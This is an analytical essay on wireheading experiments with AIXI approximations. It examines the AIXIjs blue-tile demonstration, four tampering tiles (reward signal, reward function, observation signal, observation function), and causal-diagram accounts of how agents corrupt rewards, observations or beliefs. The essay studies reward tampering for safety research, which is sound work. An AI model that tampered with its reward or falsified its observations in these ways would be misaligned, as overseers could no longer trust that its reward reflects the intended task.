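The tests used well-known small problems, and in most of them the agent can't observe the full state of its environment. In the one-dimensional maze and the 4×4 grid, every observation is the same, so the agent has to work out where it is from its own moves. In Tiger, there is a tiger behind one door and a pot of gold behind another. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the gold's door gives +10. Listening gives a reward of −1 and correctly indicates where the tiger is 85 percent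 of the time. In Extended Tiger, the reward for the gold is 30, but the agent has to stand up before it can open a door, and listening works only while it is sitting.

Veness and colleagues first let the agent explore and learn, then switched exploration off and measured its average reward over 5,000 steps. The table shows what the agent needed to reach optimal or nearly optimal play on a machine with two quad-core processors.

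| Domain | Steps of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Average reward per step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
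| Rock-paper-scissors, biased opponent | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The scores are not comparable across rows because each domain has its own rewards. In Kuhn poker, for instance, the best possible average against this opponent is 1/18 per round, or about 0.06. The domains also differ greatly in how much planning time and experience they need. At 10.6 seconds per action, 5,000 steps of Tiger take almost 15 hours, while poker needs little planning but five million steps of experience.

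MC-AIXI-CTW did at least as well as two rival learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever Veness and colleagues could compare them. They also replaced ρUCT with a cruder planner that tries each first action and then acts randomly, without building a tree. This made little or no difference in most domains, but in Extended Tiger the score fell from 3.97 to −0.97. A reward device that takes several exact moves to reach would presumably be similarly hard for the cruder planner to find, so the choice of planner could determine whether an agent found it.

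The ninth domain, a partially observable Pac-Man, is much larger, with about $10^{60}$ underlying states. The agent moves through a 17×17 maze without a map. It can see nearby walls, see food and ghosts only in its direct line of sight, and smell food a few squares away. It loses 1 point per move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 when a ghost catches it. It gains 10 points for each pellet and 100 for clearing the maze. Nobody knows the best possible score, but the agent improved with both more experience and more simulations. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, though it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

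Veness and colleagues also remark that the agent had not yet learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. But they list no reward for eating a ghost, so chasing them may not have earned the agent more reward. If it didn't, the agent was following the reward it was given, which differed slightly from what a Pac-Man player would expect.

Fixed rules determine the reward in all nine domains. The agent can win a game or find the cheese, but it cannot change the rules or interfere with the bits that carry its reward. A high score therefore means that the agent succeeded at the task as its designers wrote it.

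### What the agent could learn about a reward device

Suppose one of these worlds did contain such a device. The simplest case has two actions, work and press, and a reward of either 0 or 1. The tree for the reward bit predicts it from the latest action alone. The agent has worked $n$ times without any reward and has never pressed the button, although pressing it always gives a reward of 1.

After $n$ zeros, the KT estimate for a one is $0.5/(n+1)$. At $n = 50$ this is about 1 percent, which is the agent's estimate for a reward after more work. Pressing is a new context, whose own estimate starts at one half. But CTW averages this with the estimate from the shorter context, which ignores the action and contains only zeros. The models with and without the action fit the 50 zeros equally well, so each keeps half the weight, and the estimate for a reward after pressing is about 25 percent. Since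 this is far higher than 1 percent, the agent presses. After a single rewarded press, that estimate rises to about 74 percent.

An untried action attracts the agent less when work is often rewarded. After 100 steps of work with 75 rewards, the agent expects a reward about 75 percent of the time from working and about 62 percent from pressing the button. If it looked only one step ahead, it would keep working until its random exploration made it press the button.

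Dilution also increases when the bit that identifies the device is further back in the context. If it is the fourth most recent bit, and the three after it have always been the same, the estimate for the untried device in the 50-zeros case is about 4 percent. If it is the tenth, the estimate is barely above the 1 percent for ordinary work. Real contexts are less regular, but in general the agent expects something new from an untried action only if recent bits clearly distinguish it from actions the agent has tried.

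None of these numbers depends on what the button does, so the agent would assign the same 25 percent to a button connected to nothing. If MC-AIXI-CTW pressed an untried button, that would show that the agent is optimistic about new actions when its usual rewards are low, not that it had planned to take control of its reward.

In Cohen and Hutter's magic-box example, the ideal agent AIXI could predict the result of the test with the piece of paper before trying it, because its hypotheses include the camera. A context tree contains only counts of which bits followed which, and does not represent cameras, wires or intended rewards. What the agent learns in one context carries over to another only through the recent bits they share. These statistical associations are enough for the agent to return to a device that has already produced reward, but they are not a hypothesis about what causes the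 reward.

The trees can differ on whether a particular action matters, so the planner may assign value to trying it to find out. This test can show only whether reward tends to follow the action, not whether the reward comes from the box or from the camera.

The bit coding also limits the reward a device can give. Veness and colleagues fix the number of reward bits for each domain in advance and shift the rewards to make them non-negative. In the 4×4 grid the reward has one bit, so a device can't give more than 1, the same as the reward for reaching the goal. It could still give 1 at every step, about four times the average the agent gets by reaching the goal. The cheese maze uses five bits for rewards between −10 and 10. If the shift is 10, the smallest that works, the largest reward the code can express is 21, about twice the reward for the cheese.

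Capping the reward does not remove the incentive to wirehead. Ring and Orseau also assumed that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and their agent still uses the delusion box. The cap does rule out a device with a reward so large that even a tiny probability of its existence would outweigh everything else.

### A proposal to give the agent a real computer

A participant in an online forum discussion about AIXI proposed a far more open-ended test. The agent would run on a Unix machine, observe the contents of the current directory, and act by making system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things such as open or delete a file. The experimenter would reward the agent for anything that looked interesting.

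The proposer expected little to happen, because there was no clear criterion for reward and the agent would have limited computing power. Another participant pointed out that a modern computer is far more complicated than anything an AIXI approximation had worked on, and is hard to break by acting at random. Nobody seems to have reported a result.

The forecast looks right for MC-AIXI-CTW, because many system calls need a file name or some other exact argument. An eight-letter name takes 64 bits in ordinary text coding, two thirds of the longest context in the published tests, and a random playout would almost never spell a useful one. Still, unlike the nine test domains, this setup could let the agent change the reward itself. The right system calls could do this if the program that computed the reward ran on the same machine, with its files or memory within the agent's reach. The agent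 would then be tampering with an actual mechanism rather than a tile that a designer had labeled as one.

### Later approximations of AIXI

Researchers have since widened the model class, changed the planner and removed the world model. None of the tests they describe includes a device for altering the reward.

Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022), in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, replaced the most recent bits with yes-or-no questions about the agent's history. This matters for permanent devices because a question such as "has the agent ever pressed the button?" could let the agent take a press into account thousands of steps later, when the press would be too far back for MC-AIXI-CTW to use. Someone has to supply the questions, or at least their building blocks, and the method then selects the questions that best predict reward.

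The agent was tested on four small problems and on an epidemic that spreads through a network of 1,133 people. In the epidemic, it could do nothing, vaccinate people or quarantine them. Positive tests and penalties on its actions lowered its reward, and ending the epidemic earned it a bonus. When positive tests carried a large penalty and vaccines were weak, the agent learned to quarantine people almost constantly, which ended the epidemic quickly.

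The epidemic task comes closer to wireheading than anything in the original nine domains, because positive tests only measure infections. An agent that could reduce testing could raise its reward without making anyone healthier. However, Yang-Zhao and colleagues gave the agent no action that changes who gets tested. Adding one would be a simple way to turn the experiment into a test of tampering with observations.

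In *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023), the model class can change during a run. A person supplies new candidate models, and the agent weights them by how well they predict its rewards. Every 4,000 steps in the experiments, a new model replaced the one with the lowest weight. A researcher could therefore give the agent a model that contains a reward device and see whether the agent changed its plans before using the device. The published experiments covered rock-paper-scissors, a small taxi problem and epidemic control, but did not include this test.

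Other work has focused on how the agent chooses its actions. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues defined Self-AIXI, which learns to predict its own behavior and picks the best next action assuming it will keep behaving as predicted. This avoids AIXI's search over all future plans. An approximation of Self-AIXI that also used CTW beat an AIXI approximation in three environments and tied with it in two. They mention no reward device in their summary of these experiments.

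Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, went further with AIQI, an agent that has no model of the world. It predicts the total reward that will follow each action, based on what followed similar actions before, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. They proved that it eventually comes as close to optimal as its designer wants, provided that its set of candidate predictors includes the right one. They also found that the original convergence proof for Self-AIXI relied on unjustified assumptions, and fixed this by adding some random exploration to the agent.

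Kim and Lee compared a CTW version of AIQI with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, with eight runs of each. Given the same computing time, their agent earned more reward in all three. However, to keep the running time manageable, they gave MC-AIXI-CTW only 40 simulations per action on the grid, whereas Veness and colleagues had used 500. They acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation.

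Kim and Lee suggest that AIQI could help clarify which ingredients of the theory matter for safety, and wireheading would be a natural first test. MC-AIXI-CTW can simulate pressing a button, even if it predicts the result crudely, while AIQI has no model in which to simulate anything. If both agents ended up using a reward device, comparing them could show whether planning led MC-AIXI-CTW to the device sooner, or whether both found it by accident and learned that using it produced reward.

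More computing power alone is unlikely to bring these agents much closer to AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that brute-force versions of algorithms related to AIXI would need very rapidly growing resources to achieve only linear gains in intelligence.

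## The AIXIjs demonstration: an agent walks to the tile that replaces its reward

MC-AIXI-CTW never ran in an environment where it could change its own reward, but AIXIjs includes one. In the run that Aslanides shows, an approximation of AIXI is searching a maze for the dispenser. When it comes within six steps of the blue tile, it stops searching and walks straight to the tile, which from then on gives it an enormous reward at every step. Theorists had predicted that a reward maximizer would do this. The result is less surprising than it looks because of what the agent knew at the start and the size of the tile's reward.

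### The grid and the blue tile

The standard grid in Aslanides's experiments is ten tiles by ten, and the agent starts in the top left corner. At each step it can move in one of four directions or stand still. The penalty is 1 for moving and 5 for bumping into a wall. The dispenser gives a reward of 100 with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise gives −1, like an empty tile, so the agent receives an average of 74.75 per step while standing on it. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), put the wall penalty at 10, but either figure is tiny compared with the reward from the blue tile.

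After each action, the agent receives its reward and a four-bit observation showing which of the four neighboring tiles are walls. A dispenser looks like an empty tile, so the agent has to stand on a tile to find out whether it gives a reward. One step without a reward is weak evidence, because the real dispenser also gives nothing one time in four. After four such steps in a row, the agent can be more than 99 percent sure that the tile is not the dispenser.

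The wireheading demonstration adds the blue tile to a grid of this kind. Once the agent enters the tile, every reward becomes the largest whole number that JavaScript can handle reliably, $2^{53}-1$, or about $9\times10^{15}$.

Aslanides describes this as the agent modifying its own sensors, while Majha and colleagues say the tile replaces the part of the environment that generates percepts. The second description fits the software better. In the main loop that Aslanides published with the code, the environment generates each percept, and the agent learns from it and chooses its next action. The tile doesn't change the agent's program, its way of forming beliefs or its planner. So the agent is still dualistic, and the tile is a place in the environment that permanently changes the rewards the environment gives.

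### What the agent knows at the start

The agent is AIξ, so it needs a set of candidate environments. Aslanides left out CTW because it would have learned too slowly for a practical demo. The aim was an agent that could solve a grid in about a hundred steps while somebody watched, and MC-AIXI-CTW had needed 25,000 steps on a much smaller 4×4 grid. At the end of the thesis, Aslanides listed finishing a CTW model for AIXIjs as future work.

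Aslanides instead built the model class by hand. The program makes one copy of the grid for each tile that isn't a wall and puts the dispenser on that tile. The copies are otherwise identical, so the agent knows the whole maze, its own position, the penalty for each move, how often the dispenser gives a reward, and that there is exactly one dispenser. It only has to learn which copy it is in, and at the start it assigns every copy the same probability.

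Suppose the grid has 60 open tiles, each with a starting probability of 1.67 percent. If the agent steps on one and gets no reward, Bayes' rule lowers that tile's probability to 0.42 percent and raises each of the others to 1.69 percent. If the agent gets a reward of 100, the search ends, because that reward had zero probability under every other candidate.

Aslanides would have preferred a richer model class in some respects, since a maze is less interesting when the agent already knows it. But there are far too many possible mazes to list. Even a six-by-six grid of only walls and empty tiles has $2^{36}$ layouts, about 69 billion, which is more than a laptop's memory can hold.

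AIXIjs has a second kind of model, in which the agent holds separate beliefs about each tile and discovers the walls as it goes. In this model, a tile can be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap that the agent can't leave. As Aslanides describes it, the model has no category for a tile that changes all later rewards. An agent using it might still walk onto the blue tile while exploring, but it couldn't plan to do so to get the new reward.

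The planner is ρUCT with the AIXIjs defaults ($m=6$, $\kappa=600$ and a discount factor of 0.99) and an exploration constant of $C=1$. Aslanides confirms the six-step horizon for the blue-tile run and doesn't give different values for the other parameters. With these settings, a run of 200 steps takes about ten seconds on an ordinary desktop computer, and planning takes more than 99 percent of that time.

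### The run

Aslanides gives the experiment one paragraph and a two-frame figure. In the first frame, the agent has been exploring normally in search of the dispenser and has just come close enough for the blue tile to fall within its planning horizon. It stops searching and heads for the tile. The second frame shows the grid in yellow and black to indicate that every percept now brings the maximum reward. According to the caption, the agent has lost interest in doing anything useful, "as every action is bliss".

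The agent searches for the dispenser first only because its planning horizon is so short. With a discount factor of 0.99, standing on the dispenser forever is worth about 7,475, while receiving the blue tile's reward forever is worth about $9\times10^{17}$. An ideal planner with the same knowledge would leave the dispenser for the blue tile even if it were more than 3,000 steps away, and no route on a ten-by-ten grid needs to be nearly that long. Such a planner would therefore walk to the blue tile from the first step and never look for the dispenser.

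A short horizon does much less harm to the search for the dispenser. The agent starts out thinking that any open tile might be the dispenser, so it nearly always expects some reward from a tile close by. Aslanides found that a horizon of only two steps was often enough, because the agent could "follow its nose". Nothing similar guides the agent to the blue tile. The agent knows exactly where that reward is, but the planner doesn't factor it in until the tile is within six steps. So whether a run ends in wireheading depends partly on whether the search happens to bring the agent near the tile.

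Even then, the planner can miss the tile. Suppose the tile is at the end of a corridor one tile wide. With five actions available at each step, there are 15,625 possible six-step sequences, and only one of them reaches the tile from six steps away. If the planner's simulations are roughly random until it finds something good, 600 of them have about a 4 percent chance of including that sequence. From five steps away, the agent can waste one step and still arrive, so 20 sequences work and the chance rises to about 54 percent. From four steps away, the planner is almost certain to find the tile.

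The planner finds the tile more easily on open ground. If the tile is three steps across and three steps down, with no walls between, there are 20 shortest routes of six steps each, and the planner has about a 54 percent chance of finding one. An agent that turns toward the tile as soon as it comes within range therefore does about as well as its planner allows.

The planner may also have to find the blue tile more than once. AIXIjs keeps the useful part of its search from one step to the next only if the agent has learned nothing in between. Each new tile usually changes the agent's beliefs about where the dispenser is, so the planner starts again and could in principle fail to find the blue tile when the agent is already halfway there.

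After the agent has entered the tile, all actions bring the same reward, so it has no reason to prefer one. Aslanides reports that another AIXIjs agent, which values only information, wanders at random once it has learned all it can, because the software breaks ties at random. A wireheaded agent should wander in much the same way. It might cross the dispenser, but this would not change its reward. Nothing in the grid can take the reward away, so the agent has no need to guard it.

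The evidence for this well-known demonstration is thin. Aslanides averaged most of the other experiments over 50 runs and plotted the results, but shows only one illustrative run of the demonstration and gives no success rate. Aslanides and colleagues left it out of their conference paper on the software. The success rate is probably below 100 percent because the planner is limited, and Majha and colleagues found that their own agents sometimes missed the opportunity to wirehead.

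### How the agent knows about the tile

The agent's model almost certainly includes what the blue tile does, although Aslanides's account of the run doesn't say whether it does. The agent can't see the tile, because its four observation bits only show walls and the blue color is there for the human viewer. It also hasn't been on the tile before it turns toward it. The planner must therefore have simulated a walk to the tile in one of the candidate environments in the model class and found the enormous reward there.

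This also fits the way Aslanides builds the candidates. Each one is a working copy of the grid that generates simulated percepts for the planner in the same way as the real grid generates real ones, so if the grid contains a blue tile, the copies do too. One copy may be an exception. The published procedure skips only walls when it places the dispenser, so if Aslanides used it unchanged, one copy would have the dispenser on top of the blue tile. With 60 open tiles, the agent would then have started about 98 percent sure that the blue tile worked.

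Aslanides also states on the website that AIξ generally assumes its model class contains the true environment. This is a harmless convenience in most of the demonstrations, but here it means the designer told the agent where the device was and what it did.

The run therefore shows what a reward maximizer does with a device it already knows about. Unlike the agent in Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's example of the camera and the magic box, this agent doesn't have to work out that its reward comes from a mechanism it could tamper with. Ring and Orseau had also assumed that their agent already considered the delusion box likely to exist, and Aslanides wrote that assumption into the program.

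Still, the run shows more than trial and error, because the agent goes to the tile for a reward it has predicted but never received.

If none of the candidates had included the tile's effect, the agent would have treated the tile like any other possible location of the dispenser, and might have walked onto it during the search. It would then have received an enormous reward to which every candidate had given a probability of zero. Updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule would have meant dividing zero by zero, which in JavaScript gives NaN ("not a number"), so the agent would have had no usable beliefs afterward. With this kind of model class, the software therefore can't show an agent discovering a device that its designer left out.

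A small change would have made the demonstration a better test. Aslanides could have made two versions of each candidate, one in which the blue tile works and one in which it does nothing, and given the agent some evidence about which was true. The agent would then have had to decide whether to walk to the tile. Its choice would have depended on the evidence only if the tile's reward were much smaller.

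### How much the tile pays

The blue tile gives a reward of $9\times10^{15}$ per step, as much as the dispenser gives in about 120 trillion steps. AIXIjs runs at roughly 20 steps per second, so the agent would have to stand on the dispenser for about 190,000 years to match one step on the blue tile.

With a reward of this size, it hardly matters how strongly the agent believes in the tile. Suppose that the agent can either stay for six steps on a dispenser that always pays 100, or try a tile that would pay only once within the horizon and might not work. It should try the tile if the probability $p$ that it works satisfies

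$$p\times 9\times10^{15} > 600,$$

which means that $p$ only has to be greater than about $7\times10^{-14}$, or one in 15 trillion. An agent with 100 equally likely candidates gives each of them a probability of 1 percent, which is about 150 billion times the threshold. An ideal planner would go for the tile even if it worked in just one of them.

Ring and Orseau's agent is much harder to tempt. With their capped rewards and a similar dispenser, it was certain to use the delusion box only above a probability of 80 percent. The AIXIjs demonstration does not test this part of the theory, because no plausible amount of doubt could have changed its agent's choice.

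The planner in AIXIjs could not act on a probability as small as $7\times10^{-14}$. For each simulated percept, it first picks a candidate at random, in proportion to the agent's beliefs, so its 3,600 simulated steps would almost never include a candidate that unlikely. Sampling therefore happens to protect a planner against very large and very improbable rewards. That protection made no difference here, because the tile worked in all or nearly all of the candidates.

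### A tile that pays no more than the dispenser

Suppose Aslanides had capped the tile's reward at 100, the most the dispenser can give. The tile would still be better in the long run because it gives its reward every time. Suppose also that an agent has already found the dispenser and is one step from it and four steps from the blue tile.

If the agent goes to the dispenser, it earns an average of 74.75 per step from the first step, or 448.5 over six steps. If it goes to the tile, it loses 1 for each of three moves over empty tiles and then receives 100 at each of the fourth, fifth and sixth steps, for a total of 297. So an agent with the default six-step horizon goes to the dispenser. Over a horizon of $m$ steps without discounting, the dispenser yields $74.75m$ and the tile yields $100(m-3)-3$.

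| Planning horizon | Average total from the dispenser | Total from the capped tile |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 448.5 | 297 |
| 9 | 672.75 | 597 |
| 12 | 897 | 897 |
| 13 | 971.75 | 997 |
| 20 | 1,495 | 1,697 |

The two options tie at a horizon of 12 steps, and the agent prefers the tile from 13. The threshold is still 13 with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. Aslanides lists typical horizons for AIXIjs as 2 to 12 steps, so this agent would not clearly prefer the tile at any of them. An ideal planner with the same discount factor would prefer it even from 29 steps away. If someone ran this version and the agent stayed at the dispenser, the short horizon alone would explain the result, so it would not show that AIXI resists wireheading.

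The cap matters much less for an agent that has not found the dispenser, like the one in Aslanides's figure. Suppose 50 tiles are still equally likely to hold the dispenser. Even if the agent checked a new tile at every step and recognized the dispenser at once, it could expect a total reward of only about 26 from six more steps of searching. A capped tile six steps away would yield 95, a single reward of 100 minus 1 for each of the five moves before it. The agent would go to the tile in this case too, if its planner found the route.

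A tile with the same reward as the dispenser would have given the agent enough reason to abandon its search, so the published run didn't need a reward of $9\times10^{15}$. Only an agent that had already found the dispenser would need a larger reward to leave it. In the four-step example, any reward above 150.5 would be enough, and the published reward is about 60 trillion times that threshold.

### What such a reward does to the planner

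A very large reward also interferes with the planner, ρUCT. It divides each action's average simulated reward by the horizon times the reward range, then adds an exploration term. On the ordinary grid, rewards run from −5 to 100, so the planner divides by $6\times105=630$. Six steps on the dispenser then score about 0.71. With 600 simulations, the exploration term is at most about 2.5.

Each AIXIjs environment specifies this range as a minimum and maximum reward, which the agent receives before it starts. Aslanides does not give the values for the grid with the blue tile, and both obvious choices cause problems.

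If the maximum stayed at 100, a single simulated visit to the tile would score about $1.4\times10^{13}$, far more than any exploration term could offset. The planner would then use all its remaining simulations on whichever first action had led to the tile, which might be a poor choice. If that first successful simulation began with the agent standing still and reached the tile at the last moment, the planner would not test whether moving at once got there sooner. The agent would probably still reach the tile eventually, but not always by the best route.

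If the maximum was $9\times10^{15}$, the planner would divide by about $5.4\times10^{16}$. It would then handle the tile sensibly, since three payments would score 0.5. But six steps on the dispenser would score less than one part in 100 trillion, so the exploration term would decide which actions to simulate until a simulation reached the tile. The planner would give each of the five possible first actions about 120 of its 600 simulations, however promising the action was. The agent could still choose reasonably well, because its final decision uses the unscaled averages. But those averages would come mostly from undirected simulated walks, so the agent would be worse at finding the dispenser.

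Aslanides had this problem with another agent in AIXIjs, the Shannon knowledge-seeking agent, which values improbable percepts and so has no upper limit on its utility. Setting the assumed maximum too high has the same effect as making the exploration constant too large, while setting it too low can let one extreme value overwhelm the exploration term. Aslanides chose an arbitrary maximum of 1,000, suspected that this explained some of the agent's poor choices, and left open whether the planner could adjust its scale as it ran.

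In the wireheading demonstration, once a simulation had reached the tile, the planner's final decision would favor it under either setting, so the range probably doesn't explain why the agent wireheaded. It could affect how well the agent searched beforehand, how directly it walked to the tile, and any measured success rate. A tile that gave a reward of 151 would avoid the problem. The planner would divide by 936, and both the tile and the dispenser in the four-step example would score about 0.48.

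## Four ways to tamper, tried on the same software

The blue tile that Aslanides built replaces the agent's reward directly, but an agent could also rewrite the rule that turns events into rewards, or feed its sensors false information. Majha and colleagues listed six places where an agent could interfere. They added three tiles to AIXIjs, which together with the original covered four of the six. They report that their agents wireheaded, though not in every run. They did much of the work at the third AI Safety Camp, in Avila, Spain, and published it in the proceedings of an AI safety workshop held in Macao in August 2019.

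### Six places to interfere

The list builds on a method from *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018). You draw a causal diagram with a point for each part of the agent and its world, and an arrow wherever one part can affect another. Then you check whether the agent's actions could change each part in a way the designers did not want.

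In the simplest diagram, the agent's action affects the state of the world, and the state determines the observation and the reward. The designers want the action to directly affect only the state, so that a cleaning robot gets its reward by cleaning. But the robot's sensors and memory are part of the same world as the floor, so its actions might affect them directly too. Majha and colleagues draw the intended influence as a green arrow and the unintended ones as red arrows.

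A programmer writes a reward function, which determines how much reward each state of the world gives, and an observation function, which determines the sensor readings. At each step these functions produce a reward signal and an observation signal. The most detailed diagram also includes the agent's belief about the state of the world and the procedure that updates this belief.

| What the agent changes | What happens afterward | When this can raise reward | Tile in AIXIjs |
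|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | The agent receives the maximum reward | In every diagram | Yes (the original) |
| Reward function | Every state pays the maximum | In every diagram | Yes |
| Observation signal | The agent receives the best-paid observation | If reward depends on observations | Yes |
| Observation function | Every state produces the best-paid observation | If reward depends on observations | Yes |
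| Belief | The agent believes whatever pays best | If reward depends on beliefs | No |
| Belief update | Every observation supports the best-paid belief | If reward depends on beliefs | No |

According to Everitt and Hutter, changing the reward signal affects only the current step, while changing the reward function can have a lasting effect. Majha and colleagues assume that no human corrects the reward function once the agent is running.

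### When false observations pay

Suppose a cleaning robot loses 1 point per step for each piece of dirt on the floor, and the reward depends directly on the true state of the floor. Covering its camera does not increase its reward. Majha and colleagues argue that the agent in this case has no incentive to change its observations.

They think this case is unrealistic, because a real reward function has to rely on some sensor. The reward is then

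$$r_t = R_t(o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the observation and $R_t$ is the current reward function. Now the robot loses a point for each piece of dirt it *sees*. If there are five pieces and it removes one per step, its rewards over five steps are −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0, for a total of −10. If it covers its camera at once, the total is 0.

In the first case, the agent does have an incentive to influence its observations. It uses them to choose its actions, so it has a reason to make them more accurate even if its reward doesn't depend on them. Everitt and colleagues allow for this and conclude only that such an agent has no *other* reason to influence what it observes. For the same reason, faking observations harms a robot that navigates with the same camera its reward function uses, because the robot can no longer see where it is going. With separate cameras, it could fool one and navigate with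 the other.

Everitt and colleagues also warn that a causal diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot establish one, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another, not that it does or that the effect is worth pursuing. The red arrows therefore show where an agent might have an incentive to tamper. Whether it has one depends on the probabilities and rewards involved.

The belief diagram addresses a 2012 proposal by the AI researcher Bill Hibbard that rewards should depend on the agent's model of the world. A robot that closes its eyes still believes that the floor is dirty, so closing them would no longer increase its reward. Majha and colleagues answer that a robot able to edit its own memory could write in the belief that the floor is clean.

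Whether the agent would want to edit its beliefs depends on how it evaluates plans. An agent that predicts its edited beliefs and counts the reward calculated from them will rate the edit highly, while one that judges the plan with its current model will predict that the floor stays dirty. Everitt and colleagues analyze two agents of this second kind, with a fixed reward function and a predictive model that affects the world only through the agent's actions. One may want to preserve its predictive model, and the other has no reason to influence it. An appendix to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that basing a utility function on the agent's model doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid self-delusion, because some utility functions directly reward it.

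### What the four tiles did

Majha and colleagues used grids from 7×7 to 20×20 tiles. They say that the agent knew the position of everything except the dispenser. This supports the conclusion that the agent in the original demonstration knew about the blue tile in advance.

- **Reward signal.** This is the original tile. The display shows a gold tile following the agent around.
- **Reward function.** The tile rewrites the function so that every state pays the maximum, and the display shows the whole grid in gold. The agent chose to wirehead.
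- **Observation signal.** The tile replaces all later observations, so that the agent seems to be surrounded by dispensers that always pay. The agent again ended up wireheading.
- **Observation function.** The tile changes how locations produce observations, so that every location appears to contain such a dispenser. The paper presents this simulation as similar to the previous one and doesn't separately describe what the agent did.

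The agents did not always find the opportunity to wirehead, which Majha and colleagues attribute to limited computing power. They report that the agents wireheaded consistently with a high enough planning horizon, but don't say how high it was, how many runs they made or how often the agents succeeded. Without walls, crossing from one corner to the opposite one takes 12 steps on the smallest grid and 38 on the largest, so a "high enough" horizon could differ a lot between grids.

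Success rates would have been easy to collect, because Aslanides had included a function in AIXIjs that runs many simulations and saves the results to a file. But the evidence consists mostly of pictures of single simulations, plus a comparison between one run without a blue tile and one with the original tile.

Majha and colleagues also don't fully explain how the observation tiles work. In the standard grid, a dispenser looks like an empty tile, and the reward does not depend on the observation. Changing only the observations would not change the reward, so the agent would have no reason to visit the tile. They must have changed how the program computes rewards or made the tile change the rewards as well, but they don't say which. If the tile also changes the rewards, the observation tiles are reward tiles with different pictures.

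An obvious control would have been to put the same observation tile in two grids, one where the reward depends on observations and one where it comes directly from the state. The theory predicts that the agent will seek out the tile in the first grid and treat it as ordinary floor in the second. The paper reports no test of this prediction, which is the least trivial one in the diagrams.

### Four findings or one?

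I would count the four tiles as one finding.

The distinction between reward signals and reward functions disappears in these grids because every tile has a permanent effect. Suppose a tile is four steps away and gives a reward of $c$ at every step once the agent enters it. By the same sum as for the capped blue tile, walking straight there yields a total reward of $3c-3$ over a six-step horizon. The formula is the same for all four tiles, and only $c$ can differ. The planner uses simulated percepts and not the code that produces them, so it values a reward-signal tile and a reward-function tile equally if they give the same reward.

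Everitt and Hutter show more generally that, for an agent that maximizes its reward signal, any history in which every reward is the maximum is optimal, however the agent corrupted its rewards. If an agent had used three of the tiles and ignored an equally good fourth, the explanation would probably have been a bug or an unlucky search. One reader's reply to *clarifying wireheading terminology* similarly traces the different kinds of tampering to a single cause, the agent's attempt to increase its future reward signal.

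The size of $c$ might make the observation tiles more interesting than the original. Majha and colleagues say that the agent observes dispensers that always give a reward, but don't say how large it is. If the reward is 100, the tile is as tempting as the capped blue tile, and an agent that had already found the ordinary dispenser might stay there.

Testing the tiles on a different kind of agent would be more informative. Everitt and Hutter describe one that simulates possible futures and scores them with its current reward function. It would gain nothing from changing the reward signal or the reward function, but its current function could still give false observations a high score. If this agent ignored two tiles and went for the other two, that would be evidence that the categories correspond to different weaknesses. An ordinary reward maximizer can't provide this evidence because it has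 the same reason to use all four tiles.

Majha and colleagues don't explain why they ran no belief tiles. One likely obstacle is that an AIXIjs environment gives the agent percepts but cannot write to its beliefs. A belief tile would need a new connection from the environment to the agent's beliefs, and a planner that could simulate the change.

AIXIjs already contains a suitable agent for the experiment. Its Kullback-Leibler knowledge-seeking agent gets utility from reducing its uncertainty, so its utility depends on its beliefs. With 60 equally likely locations for the dispenser, its uncertainty is $\log_2 60$, or about 5.9 bits. A tile that made the agent certain of a random location would remove all 5.9 bits at once, even though the agent would have learned nothing and would probably be wrong. An experiment showing whether the agent goes to that tile would be a new finding.

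### Dualistic and partially embedded agents

Majha and colleagues wanted a definition of wireheading that applied to any agent and environment and was based on behavior rather than on how the agent represents its reward. They call an agent dualistic if, in the diagram, its action affects only the state of the world, and partially embedded if its action also affects something else, such as the reward function.

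For an environment $q$, let $\Pi_D(q)$ be the policies of the dualistic agent and $\Pi_P(q)$ those of the partially embedded one. A partially embedded agent is *wirehead-vulnerable* if

$$\Pi_D(q)\neq\Pi_P(q)$$

in every "non-simple" environment, meaning one where neither set contains all possible policies. It is *strongly* wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets never have a policy in common. The idea is to compare an agent with a twin that cannot affect its own parts. If a working blue tile makes the agent behave differently from a twin for which the tile does nothing, the agent is vulnerable.

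The sets have to contain the policies the agents would choose, not all those available to them, because both twins can make the same moves. Requiring a difference in *some* environment, rather than in "every" environment, would also fit the idea better. Suppose both twins know of a dispenser next to them that always gives a reward of 100, while the blue tile gives only 50. Both go to the dispenser and stay there. Under a literal reading of "every", one such grid is enough to make the agent not wirehead-vulnerable, even if it wireheads whenever the tile gives more.

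A deeper problem is that the same program can count as either kind of agent. Suppose the state of the grid includes a record of whether the agent has entered the blue tile. The reward is then a fixed function of the state, and the agent's actions affect only the state, so the agent is dualistic. If we instead draw the reward function as a separate node that changes when the agent enters the tile, the agent becomes partially embedded, even though the code is the same. Everitt and colleagues accept that their own definition also depends on which part of the environment we interpret as the reward function.

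This weakens the claim by Majha and colleagues that their experiments are among the first examples of wireheading distinct from a misspecified reward. One could equally describe the original tile as a mistake in the scoring rules, which give a reward of $9\times10^{15}$ per step to an agent that has stood on that tile.

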